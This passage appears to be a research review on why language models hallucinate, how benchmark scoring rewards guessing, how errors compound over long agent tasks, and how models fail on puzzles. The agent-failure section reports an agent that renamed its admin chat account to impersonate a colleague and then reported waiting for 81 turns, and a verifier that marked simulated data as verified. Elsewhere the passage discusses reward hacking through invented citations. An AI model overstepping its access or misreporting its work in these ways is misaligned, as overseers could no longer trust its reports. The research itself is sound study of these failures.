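OpenAI's own models show how this distorts a comparison. Kalai and colleagues gave two of them the 4,326 factual questions of a test called SimpleQA:

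| Model | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it gives more than three times as many false answers. It doesn't seem to know more than GPT-5-mini. When the models were told that wrong answers carried no penalty and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered nearly everything and was right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

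Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses another language model to grade responses to real users' questions on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 points for a response that does not help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair response with some hallucinations, so a model may score higher there too by bluffing than by admitting that it does not know.

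Developers use such scores to decide which data and training methods to keep. Reinforcement learning can also build the incentive to guess into training. According to *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), the standard reward for short factual questions is one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of uncertainty.

Even if a model can use a search engine, guessing still has a better expected score than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful. That may be partly why the legal research tools in Magesh's study still made things up.

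### Making wrong answers expensive

Kalai and colleagues propose a remedy that some school exams have long used, which is to deduct points for wrong answers. For a chosen confidence threshold t, a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 version prints 2, which is a slip.) A model with a probability q of being right can expect

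q − 3(1 − q) = 4q − 3

points from answering. At 90% confidence this is 0.6, so it should answer. At 60% it is −0.6, so it should abstain. At exactly 75% the two choices are equal.

With this penalty, o4-mini would average −2.10 points per question on the results above and GPT-5-mini −0.46. This reverses their order, but both would do worse than a program that always abstains, which would score 0. However, nobody had told the models about a penalty.

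Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the penalty for a wrong answer, an arrangement they call an "open rubric". Without a stated penalty, a model has no basis for setting its level of caution, and different penalties will favour different models. With one, the same model can guess when wrong answers carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high. They also want to change the scoring of existing benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has less effect if the main rankings continue to reward guesses.

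The net score on AA-Omniscience already works roughly like a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, so guessing improves the expected score only when confidence is above 50%. Kalai and colleagues consider this an improvement but doubt that one threshold suits every use. A wrong guess about an acronym matters less than a wrong guess about how much weight a lift can carry.

An experiment on four leading models of late 2025 tested how abstaining affects their scores. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer; otherwise it abstained. The results below are for questions with no stated penalty. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a point because of rounding.

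| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with the check | Wrong, with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed 7 points of GPT-5's right answers and 30 points of its wrong ones. Most users would probably accept that trade-off, but a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models. Some of the right answers it removed may have been lucky guesses, since the model gave a different answer on its other try.

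Stating the penalty helped even without the check. With a penalty of 1, Grok 4's average score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the question mentioned the rule, and GPT-5's rose from 0.05 to 0.18. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models had negative scores without the check, so they would have done better never to answer. They adjusted to the penalty, but not enough, because they overestimated how often they were right, and changing the instructions does not correct that.

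### Do the incentives really cause the inventions?

The account of post-training is weaker than the theorem about pretraining. It includes a proof that guessing maximises a certain score, but the claim that models guess because developers pursue that score is only an assumption. GPT-5-mini fits this assumption poorly, because it left 63% of the questions unanswered even though it came from a company that competes on the usual leaderboards. Benchmarks that reward guessing make abstention less attractive, but developers choose their own training rewards and can evidently train a model to abstain if they are willing to lose a little accuracy.

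Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested the related idea that training might favour invented references. "Reward hacking" means scoring well on a stand-in for the real goal while doing worse on the goal itself. Training could reward fake references because a grader who doesn't check them sees an answer that seems as well supported as one with real references. Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly available models, from base models to fully post-trained ones. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct source.

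Post-trained models invented far more citations than base models, 56.7% against 4.8%. The low figure for base models does not necessarily contradict the theorem about pretraining, because a base model may continue the text without citing anything. Asking for citations also had a larger effect on post-trained models, by 47.8 percentage points, and a comparison with requests for longer answers showed that length alone did not explain the difference.

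Before the experiment, Naboulsi had registered a more specific prediction. If rewards drive the inventions, post-training should increase them most on the questions where inventing is most tempting. This did not happen in the experiment or in a larger analysis of fifteen models. Post-trained models may invent citations simply because they have learned to follow instructions and were told to give citations. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", and proving it would require changing the reward during training and seeing whether the inventions change with it. The models were also fairly small, with 8 to 72 billion weights, so the rates don't carry over to the leading models of 2026.

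### Training models to abstain

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports an experiment on short factual questions that changed the reward used to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model that rarely abstained, even on questions it got wrong. The new reward gave one point for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty and none for a wrong answer. After training, the model abstained on 55.2% of questions in PopQA, a test of factual recall, and 27.5% in GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms (a model that started at 40% would stay above 34%). It abstained mainly on questions that it would otherwise have got wrong.

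This is fairly direct evidence that the reward affects how often a model guesses. The method works surprisingly well, given that a model could get the maximum reward by abstaining on everything. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* explains that the easiest way to raise the reward with little change in behaviour is to keep the confident correct answers and abstain on the rest. The result therefore depends on how strongly training holds the model to its earlier behaviour.

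Other methods give abstention a lower reward than a correct answer. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining substantially reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, and that larger models handled these rewards best.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) describes a reward for search agents that varies with the question. If the agent has an estimated probability p of answering correctly, abstaining earns 1 − p before further adjustments. On a question it gets right 80% of the time, abstaining earns 0.2 and answering earns 0.8 on average. On a question it gets right 20% of the time, these figures are reversed. The method never sets p below a small minimum, such as 5%, so that the agent does not give up on hard questions too early. An extra penalty discourages the agent from adopting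 only one kind of behaviour.

That precaution matters because an agent still in training will fail at many questions that it could later learn to answer. If it gets a high reward for abstaining from the start, it may never try these questions and so never learn to answer them. *KARL* (2026), which proposes another training method of this kind, describes the balance between usefulness and fewer hallucinations as still underexplored.

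The right balance between guessing and admitting ignorance depends on what the answer is for, so researchers cannot find it through better measurement alone. Someone trying to remember the name of a film may want the model's best guess, while a lawyer looking for a precedent would rather have no case than a false one. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely say how confident a model should be before it answers, so the model usually has to infer from the request how much a wrong answer would matter.

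## Do small errors at each step make long tasks impossible?

A wrong guess at a birthday spoils one answer. In a long task, a mistake can also spoil everything that builds on it, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued since 2023 that this dooms models that write one token at a time. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, put the argument on a single slide. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

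P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

However small e is, this falls towards zero exponentially as n grows. LeCun concluded that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

The same reasoning applies to the steps of a task. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its probability of getting through n steps is pⁿ. This assumes that every step carries the same risk, whatever happened earlier, and that the model never corrects anything, so a single error ruins the task. Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the algebra is fine and the dispute is over whether real systems meet these conditions. LeCun also called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, which Sawtell-Rickson (2025) discusses in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*.

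### One formula, two conclusions

The formula also gives the horizon length, the number of steps that a model can complete at a chosen success rate s. Setting pⁿ = s and taking logarithms gives n × ln p = ln s, so

n = ln s / ln p.

With a step accuracy of 99% and a success rate of 50%, this is ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 ≈ 69 steps.

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success | Steps at 99% success |
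|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 10 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 | 100 |

Pessimists assume that a model's accuracy per step stays the same as the task gets longer. At 99.9% accuracy per step, the model would have only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps and almost no chance of completing 10,000. For 99% reliability, the task could be only ten steps long.

The optimistic case holds the success rate fixed and looks at how task length grows as the model improves. When errors are rare, the 50% horizon, the number of steps a model can complete half the time, is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that progress on short tests can look slower than it is. For the horizon to double from 32 steps to 64, 128 and 256, step accuracy has to rise from 97.9% to 98.9%, 99.5% and 99.7%. Each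 gain in accuracy is about half the last, so a chart of step accuracy would seem to show progress running out even as the horizon kept doubling.

Both are correct about the formula. They differ over whether p will keep improving, which the formula can't tell them.

The result also depends on what counts as a step. LeCun's version counts each token as a step, but many wrong tokens, such as a clumsy adjective, do no harm. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that only a small share of tokens is decisive, citing a measurement in which 9% of the tokens in natural text qualified as "key". A model's ability to predict those tokens closely tracked its performance on tasks, while its ability to predict the rest hardly did. Suppose each token in a 1,000-token answer has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The answer is correct 37% of the time if every token matters, but 91% of the time if only 90 do.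 If the decisive share stays at 9%, though, longer answers contain more decisive tokens, so the probability of a correct answer still falls exponentially with length.

### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues tested whether step accuracy stays constant, using a task so simple that poor planning or missing knowledge could not explain the errors. The prompt contains a full list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. Each turn names the next word or words, and the model has to add their numbers to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the total after these two words is 57. Adding "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) brings it to −39.

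In the first experiment, seven open models with 4 to 32 billion weights got one word per turn and had to answer without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having every total correct fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per step, this would have taken about 69 turns. Larger models stayed correct for longer, although most of the smaller ones were also nearly perfect on a single step.

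The models got worse as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so an old mistake did not count twice. Accuracy still fell. The models made almost no errors when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of numbers, but they struggled to do both while keeping a running total.

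Accuracy may have fallen because the conversation had become too long or because the models' earlier mistakes led to new ones. To find out, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. After a fully correct history, the smaller models still did worse than at the start, so length was part of the problem. Much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect after the same history. But accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, even in the very large models.

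A model makes more errors when its context already contains its own errors, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest it comes from the same tendency that lets a model learn from examples in a prompt. A model produces a likely continuation of a text, and a list of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total. The snowballing of false statements about prime numbers looks like a related effect.

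Larger models still showed self-conditioning, but training for reasoning removed it. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when they were all correct. Reinforcement learning may have made the models less likely to continue a pattern and more likely to get the answer right. The software also removed the reasoning of earlier turns from the text, and the models' remaining reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers, which may have reduced the influence of old mistakes on new answers.

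Simpler remedies worked less well:

- Writing a chain of thought was not enough for the Gemma models, which still made more errors after a history with errors in it.
- Telling models to recheck the previous total helped the Gemma models at first, but the extra text used up their context sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly benefited, and they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the recheck.
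- Deleting older turns did help, but this only suits tasks in which the latest total is all that matters.

A last experiment measured the longest list of words, given all at once, that each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed six at most. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its result would imply about one error in 9,750 steps. None of these models is newer than 2025, so the results are useful for comparing them but are weak evidence of what models can do in late 2026.

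The running-sum task is also scored more strictly than most real work. One wrong total ends the count, even if the model returns to the correct total on the next turn. The experiments therefore test the assumption that the error rate stays constant, but not the assumption that errors are never corrected.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer another reason to doubt that each token carries a fixed risk of error. They propose that small inaccuracies in attention accumulate until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. Their formula predicts accuracy from the task's complexity and two numbers, which they interpret as a basic noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. Its predictions closely matched the results of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 on various repetitive tasks, though not on all of them. If they are right,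 accumulated noise alone can make a model fail at a long, simple task, without the collapse of reasoning that researchers at Apple inferred from their puzzle experiments.

### Do agents have a half-life?

It is hard to count the steps in a software project, so researchers often measure its length by how long a skilled person would take. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the compounding argument to data of this kind from METR, covering 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. Ord proposed that an agent has a constant "hazard rate", meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. If T is the agent's time horizon at 50% success, its chance of completing a task of length t is

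S(t) = 2^(−t/T).

This is the same formula as pⁿ, but with length measured in minutes instead of steps. T works like a half-life, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

Under this model, the 80% time horizon should be about a third of the 50% one, because three periods at 80% success give 0.8³ ≈ 51%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best LLM in the data, the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considered within the margin of error. Ord judged from the plots, without a formal test, that the exponential curve fitted the data about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter.

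People did not fit the pattern. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours. With a constant hazard, their success rate would have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks, or that the figures might just combine results from people of different ability.

In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate for AI agents as well. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve,

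S(t) = 2^(−(t/T)^k),

in which the hazard falls over the course of a task if k is below 1. For every AI model, k was below 1, and most values were around 0.6. For people it was about 0.37. The difference matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon. For an imaginary agent with a horizon of ten hours, the two curves give these chances of success:

| Length of task | Constant hazard (k = 1) | Falling hazard (k = 0.6) |
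|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 99% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 93% | 84% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 100 hours | 0.1% | 6% |

Hamilton's curve therefore gives a higher chance of success on long tasks than the half-life model does, and a lower chance on short ones. The task length at which this agent would succeed 99% of the time drops from about nine minutes to half a minute. The half-minute figure deserves little weight, because METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that horizons at this level of reliability are deeply uncertain.

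A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce a falling hazard even if agents never recovered from mistakes. Suppose an agent never corrects anything and has a half-life of one hour on half of its tasks and eight hours on the other half. It would complete 71% of one-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, that rate would imply 6% success on eight-hour tasks, but the agent would complete 25%, nearly all of them from the easy half. Ord raised this possibility in 2025, and METR's success rates alone can't rule it out.

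### Long tasks in 2026

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. With three attempts at each task and two agent set-ups, this came to 23,392 runs. The figures below are for the simpler set-up.

| Human time needed | Mean success | DeepSeek V3 | MiniMax M2.5 | GLM-4.5 Air |
|---|---|---|---|---|
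| Up to 5 minutes | 76.3% | 92.9% | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| 5 to 30 minutes | 59.8% | 92.9% | 93.9% | 89.9% |
| 30 to 120 minutes | 50.5% | 84.8% | 81.8% | 78.8% |
| 120 minutes or more | 52.1% | 79.8% | 82.8% | 66.7% |

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster as tasks get longer than it would if errors were independent. For example, Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the shortest tasks. They treat a task of 30 to 120 minutes as four times as long, which gives an expected success rate of 0.758⁴ ≈ 33%, but the model completed only 22.2%. By their own categories, though, the shortest tasks take up to five minutes, so the longer ones are at least six times as long. The expected rate is then at most about 19% (0.758⁶), slightly below the observed 22.2%. For the longest tasks, the same calculation suggests that success falls more slowly than it would with independent errors. DeepSeek V3 completed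 92.9% of the shortest tasks, and two hours is 24 times five minutes, so the expected rate is 0.929²⁴ ≈ 17%, but the model completed 79.8%.

That comparison is not strong evidence against pⁿ, because human time is a poor measure of the number of steps. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls from an agent, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. Scores on software tasks also fell more with length. With credit for partly completed work, they dropped from 0.90 to 0.44 between the shortest and longest categories, compared with a drop from 0.74 to 0.71 for document tasks. Much of the apparent effect of length therefore depends on the kind of work.

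The data suggest that accuracy on short tasks is a poor predictor of accuracy on long ones. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, though its lead was within the margin of error, but it fell well behind DeepSeek V3 and MiniMax M2.5 on the longest. As tasks got longer, the share of its runs that ended before it completed the first subtask rose from 1% to 25%. Khanal and colleagues attribute this to errors that reinforce one another. The long tasks may just as well have been harder from the start, since errors have little time to build up before the first subtask is complete.

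They also report "meltdowns", in which an agent stops making coherent progress. DeepSeek V3 had one in 19% of its longest runs and MiniMax M2.5 in 13%, while weaker models had almost none. This difference seems to come largely from how they detect meltdowns, which is by measuring disorder in the agent's choice of tools over a sliding window of five calls. At their threshold, a meltdown is only recorded if the agent uses at least four different tools within that window. A capable agent may do this during sensible work, and an agent that repeated one useless call forever would never be counted as having a meltdown.

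Clearer breakdowns occur in Vending-Bench, a 2025 test in which a model runs a simulated vending business. The individual decisions are simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that every model in the original test had runs that broke down after it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or fell into a loop. The errors in such runs are not independent, because once an agent is wrong about its stock, many of its later decisions are likely to be wrong for the same reason.

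### Where the errors enter

Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Under the pⁿ model, those turns would be 81 further chances to fail, but the agent had already failed before they began, and it never stopped to ask why nobody was answering.

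In the main part of their November 2026 study, Wang and colleagues looked for where 95 failed runs by teams of agents first went wrong. The model Claude read each run in full and recorded the earliest mistake that led to the failure. In runs where people had labelled the decisive mistake, Claude's choice was within one step of the label 59% of the time. Wang and colleagues did not have people check Claude's other judgements, so the percentages are rough.

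The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. If fatal errors were rare and occurred at a constant rate, the median would be close to the middle. A constant rate could still produce early errors if the agents had almost no chance of completing these tasks, and the method favours early errors because it looks for the earliest one. Still, the result fits a study of 1,794 coding-agent runs, cited by Wang and colleagues, in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later. The most common origin was a bad decision despite adequate information (42%), followed by an invented fact or result (26%).

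In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the text contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven runs. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent assigned to verify results noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

In 29 runs, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agents made a new plan that changed the next action but kept the false belief, so they ended up in a similar loop. Returning to a saved state from just before the error would have been enough to fix it in 35 runs. In another 56, the error came from the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the agents would have repeated it.

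The sample includes only failed runs by design, so it leaves out any run in which an agent noticed a mistake, fixed it and succeeded. We therefore can't use it to measure how often agents recover. Sinha and colleagues face the same limit when they look for self-conditioning in tasks other than the running sum. Using published notes on failed runs, they estimate that 20% to 48% of failures, depending on the benchmark, resemble self-conditioning.

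### What repair does to the formula

Suppose an agent makes an error at 1% of its steps but catches and undoes 90% of these errors before they do any damage. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and its horizon at 50% success rises from 69 steps to 693. If it catches 99%, the horizon is about 6,900. In general, if e is the error rate and c is the share of errors that the agent repairs, the probability of success over n steps is

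(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ.

The chance of success still falls to zero eventually, so LeCun's conclusion holds for tasks of unlimited length. For any actual task, though, the chance of success depends on how many errors go uncorrected, and an agent can reduce that number by correcting more of its mistakes, even if it makes just as many.

Miranda proposes a model in which an agent can repair its errors, so its probability of being on track levels off above zero as the task gets longer. At each step, an agent that is on track has a chance e of going off track, and one that is off track has a chance r of returning. After many steps, the probability of being on track settles at r/(e + r). With e = 1% and r = 20%, this is about 95%, whether the task has 500 steps or 5,000. Without repair, the chance of still being on track after 500 steps would be 0.7%. Miranda suggests fitting both models to data on how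 success varies with task length, particularly for systems in which a proof checker or similar program tests each step, but has not reported results.

In this second model every error can be corrected, but real tasks usually contain a few that can't. If the flight-booking agent misreads a bag fee, it can correct the total until it buys the ticket. Finding the mistake after that is not much use. Restoring a saved state may even make things worse because, as Wang and colleagues note, a restored agent can repeat actions it has already taken, including payments. So pⁿ describes the irreversible steps of a task fairly well, but their number need not grow with the amount of work. For example, an agent could spend days preparing a purchase that involves one irreversible click.

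The sizes of c and r for today's agents are less clear. They are certainly not zero, since reasoning models do go back and change their approach, and agents could hardly finish day-long software tasks if every error were fatal. But they also aren't fixed properties of a model. Self-conditioning would lower them as mistakes build up in the context, though reasoning training seems to prevent that, at least on the running-sum task. The surrounding software also matters. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that the same model can complete longer tasks when better software manages its tools, memory and retries. The survey lists as an open problem whether any general theory can predict how reliable an agent will be on a long task.

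## Do models stop reasoning when puzzles become complex?

Several studies have used puzzles to find the point at which language models fail, and some conclude that the models lack a general ability to reason. Puzzles suit these tests because their moves are easier to count than the steps in an office task. Researchers can also make a puzzle longer without changing its rules, and they can check every move with a simple program.

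### Fragments of familiar solutions

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on three kinds of problem. Two were multiplying long numbers and solving logic-grid puzzles, which use clues to work out who lives in which house and owns which pet. The third was choosing numbers from a list to get the largest possible sum without choosing any two that are adjacent, a standard exercise in dynamic programming (building a solution from solutions to smaller versions of the problem). GPT-4 got 59% of multiplications of two three-digit numbers right, and accuracy on all three tasks fell to almost zero as the problems grew.

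After extra training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had seen but failed on larger ones. The same happened when the training examples showed every step.

Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models match fragments of calculations from their training data instead of learning a general procedure. They split each calculation into its intermediate results and found that the same partial calculations appeared in training much more often for problems that the model got right. Correct answers also often followed faulty working, including 82.3% of those for multiplying a four-digit by a two-digit number, a size missing from the training data. This is good evidence of memorisation in those models, although the link between familiar fragments and correct answers is only a correlation.

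Dziri and colleagues also proved a limit for tasks that repeat one operation many times. If ε is the chance of an error at each step and c is the highest chance of returning to the right value after an error, the probability of success eventually falls to at most c/(c + ε). With ε = 1% and c = 0.01%, the limit is about 1%. Miranda's model of an agent that repairs its errors gives the same formula, but Dziri and colleagues assumed that a model recovers only by luck. That assumption was reasonable for GPT-3, but reasoning models go back and check their work.

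### Apple's four puzzles

Two years later, a group at Apple tested such models. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles:

- In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.
- In Checker Jumping, equal numbers of red and blue checkers swap sides along a line with one empty space. They can slide forward or jump over one checker of the other colour.
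- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks by moving only the top block of a stack.

The researchers made each puzzle harder by adding disks, checkers, pairs of people or blocks. In Tower of Hanoi, each extra disk doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, because the solver has to move all the smaller disks out of the way, move the largest, and then move the smaller ones back on top of it. A puzzle with n disks therefore takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

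The table shows what this requires of a model that must write out every move. The token counts assume ten tokens per move, an estimate from *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply to the Apple study. The last column applies the pⁿ formula.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Accuracy per move needed for a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 | 90.6% |
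| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97.8% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 99.7% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 99.93% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 99.98% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 99.998% |

The main experiments compared reasoning models with their standard counterparts: Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Each model made 25 attempts at each size of puzzle and could write up to 64,000 tokens. A program checked each solution by replaying its moves. A single illegal move meant failure, but the solution did not have to be the shortest.

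On the easiest puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest, both kinds scored zero. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. In River Crossing, most of them failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings to solve.

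The reasoning models wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles got harder, until the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed. The chains of thought then became shorter, although most were well below the token limit. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Since Claude's accuracy collapsed too, a sharp drop in reasoning length does not seem necessary for failure.

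In another experiment, Shojaee and colleagues put an algorithm for solving the puzzle into the prompt, but the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes. The researchers suggest that current methods may be running into "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

### Was there room for the answer?

Lawsen, who credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, argued that the experiments measured something other than reasoning. One of his objections was that a long list of moves does not fit within the token limit. This is true for 13 or more disks, and Shojaee and colleagues removed those sizes in a revised version. The limit does not explain the failures at eight disks, where the list takes up about 4% of it.

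Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models cut long answers short by choice. In one replication, a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". That would explain unfinished lists of moves, but the Apple group found wrong moves well before the end. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. Each new request started from the position that the model had reached. It still failed consistently from about eight disks, so the length of the answer was not the main obstacle. They tried each size only ten times with one model, and the split may also have made the task harder in one respect, because the model had to work out from the position of the disks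 how far along it was. (A later system that split the puzzle into single moves and cross-checked each one completed more than a million moves without an error.)

When two copies of Gemini took turns, they did worse and had trouble with as few as four disks. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to a solution. They also kept writing at length, which is further evidence that models can fail without reducing their effort.

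### Crossings that nobody could make

The objection about River Crossing was correct. With a boat for three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, and the original study counted the models' answers to these versions as failures. Shojaee and colleagues now report only smaller versions. They point out that most models had already failed at three pairs, so the main finding stands.

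Apple's result holds at least for the models Apple tested. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the puzzle. The model had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, the version that most of the models in Apple's study had failed. It also reliably solved a version with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The hardest version had five pairs and a boat for three.

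The 100-pair puzzle is long but easy. Two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, repeating until everyone is across after 197 crossings. Every actor stays with their own agent throughout. With five pairs and a boat for three, no such routine works, so the solver has to find one of very few safe sequences. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much planning a puzzle requires.

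### Writing a program instead of listing the moves

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that lists the moves for Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The models did this with "very high accuracy" in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for a reliable figure. They included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could not list the moves for eight disks itself.

One reading is that the models can plan a solution but fail to execute it. In Tower of Hanoi, planning means knowing the recursive procedure, and execution means applying it hundreds of times without losing track of the disks. On this reading, giving the models the algorithm made no difference because they already knew it.

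Shojaee and colleagues argue that programs for these puzzles are so common that a model may just reproduce one from its training data. This objection is fair, because writing a well-known program shows that the model knows the procedure, but not that it could have devised it.

They also answer that providing an algorithm did not help with Checker Jumping either, although that puzzle is less familiar. This answer is weaker than it looks because the algorithm in their prompt tries each possible move in turn and backs up whenever it reaches a dead end. A model that follows it still has to search for the solution, so this experiment, unlike the Tower of Hanoi version, does not test execution alone.

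*Planning with Transformers* (2026) also supports the execution reading. It describes a model trained specially for Tower of Hanoi that writes only symbolic instructions, while a separate module does the arithmetic. As the number of disks increased, the solutions became exponentially longer, but the number of extra training examples needed to keep success at 100% grew only linearly. The planning is evidently not that hard to learn once something else handles the arithmetic.

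Problems with execution can't fully explain the failures on River Crossing, though. The models Apple tested typically went wrong at the fourth of 11 crossings. At that point there is little to keep track of, but several tempting moves lead nowhere or break the rules, so the failures look more like bad planning. The same kind of collapse can therefore have different causes in different puzzles.

### Nine tasks and newer models

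*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, April 2026) again reported an abrupt collapse. The researchers kept three of Apple's puzzles, leaving out Blocks World, and added Sudoku, Rubik's Cube, water-jug problems, graph colouring, sums with letters in place of digits, and Boolean satisfiability (choosing true or false for each variable so that a set of conditions holds). Deterministic programs checked every answer against the exact rules.

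The researchers tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 Thinking, Qwen Plus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They leave tests with tools to future work, which suggests that the models had no tools, but they do not mention switching off built-in tools in their protocol.

Average success fell most steeply between the third and fourth levels of difficulty. Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 could handle level four of Tower of Hanoi. GPT-5 Pro did best overall, with about 80% of its answers correct, and it solved the satisfiability problems up to level six. Nearly every model failed at Sudoku at every level.

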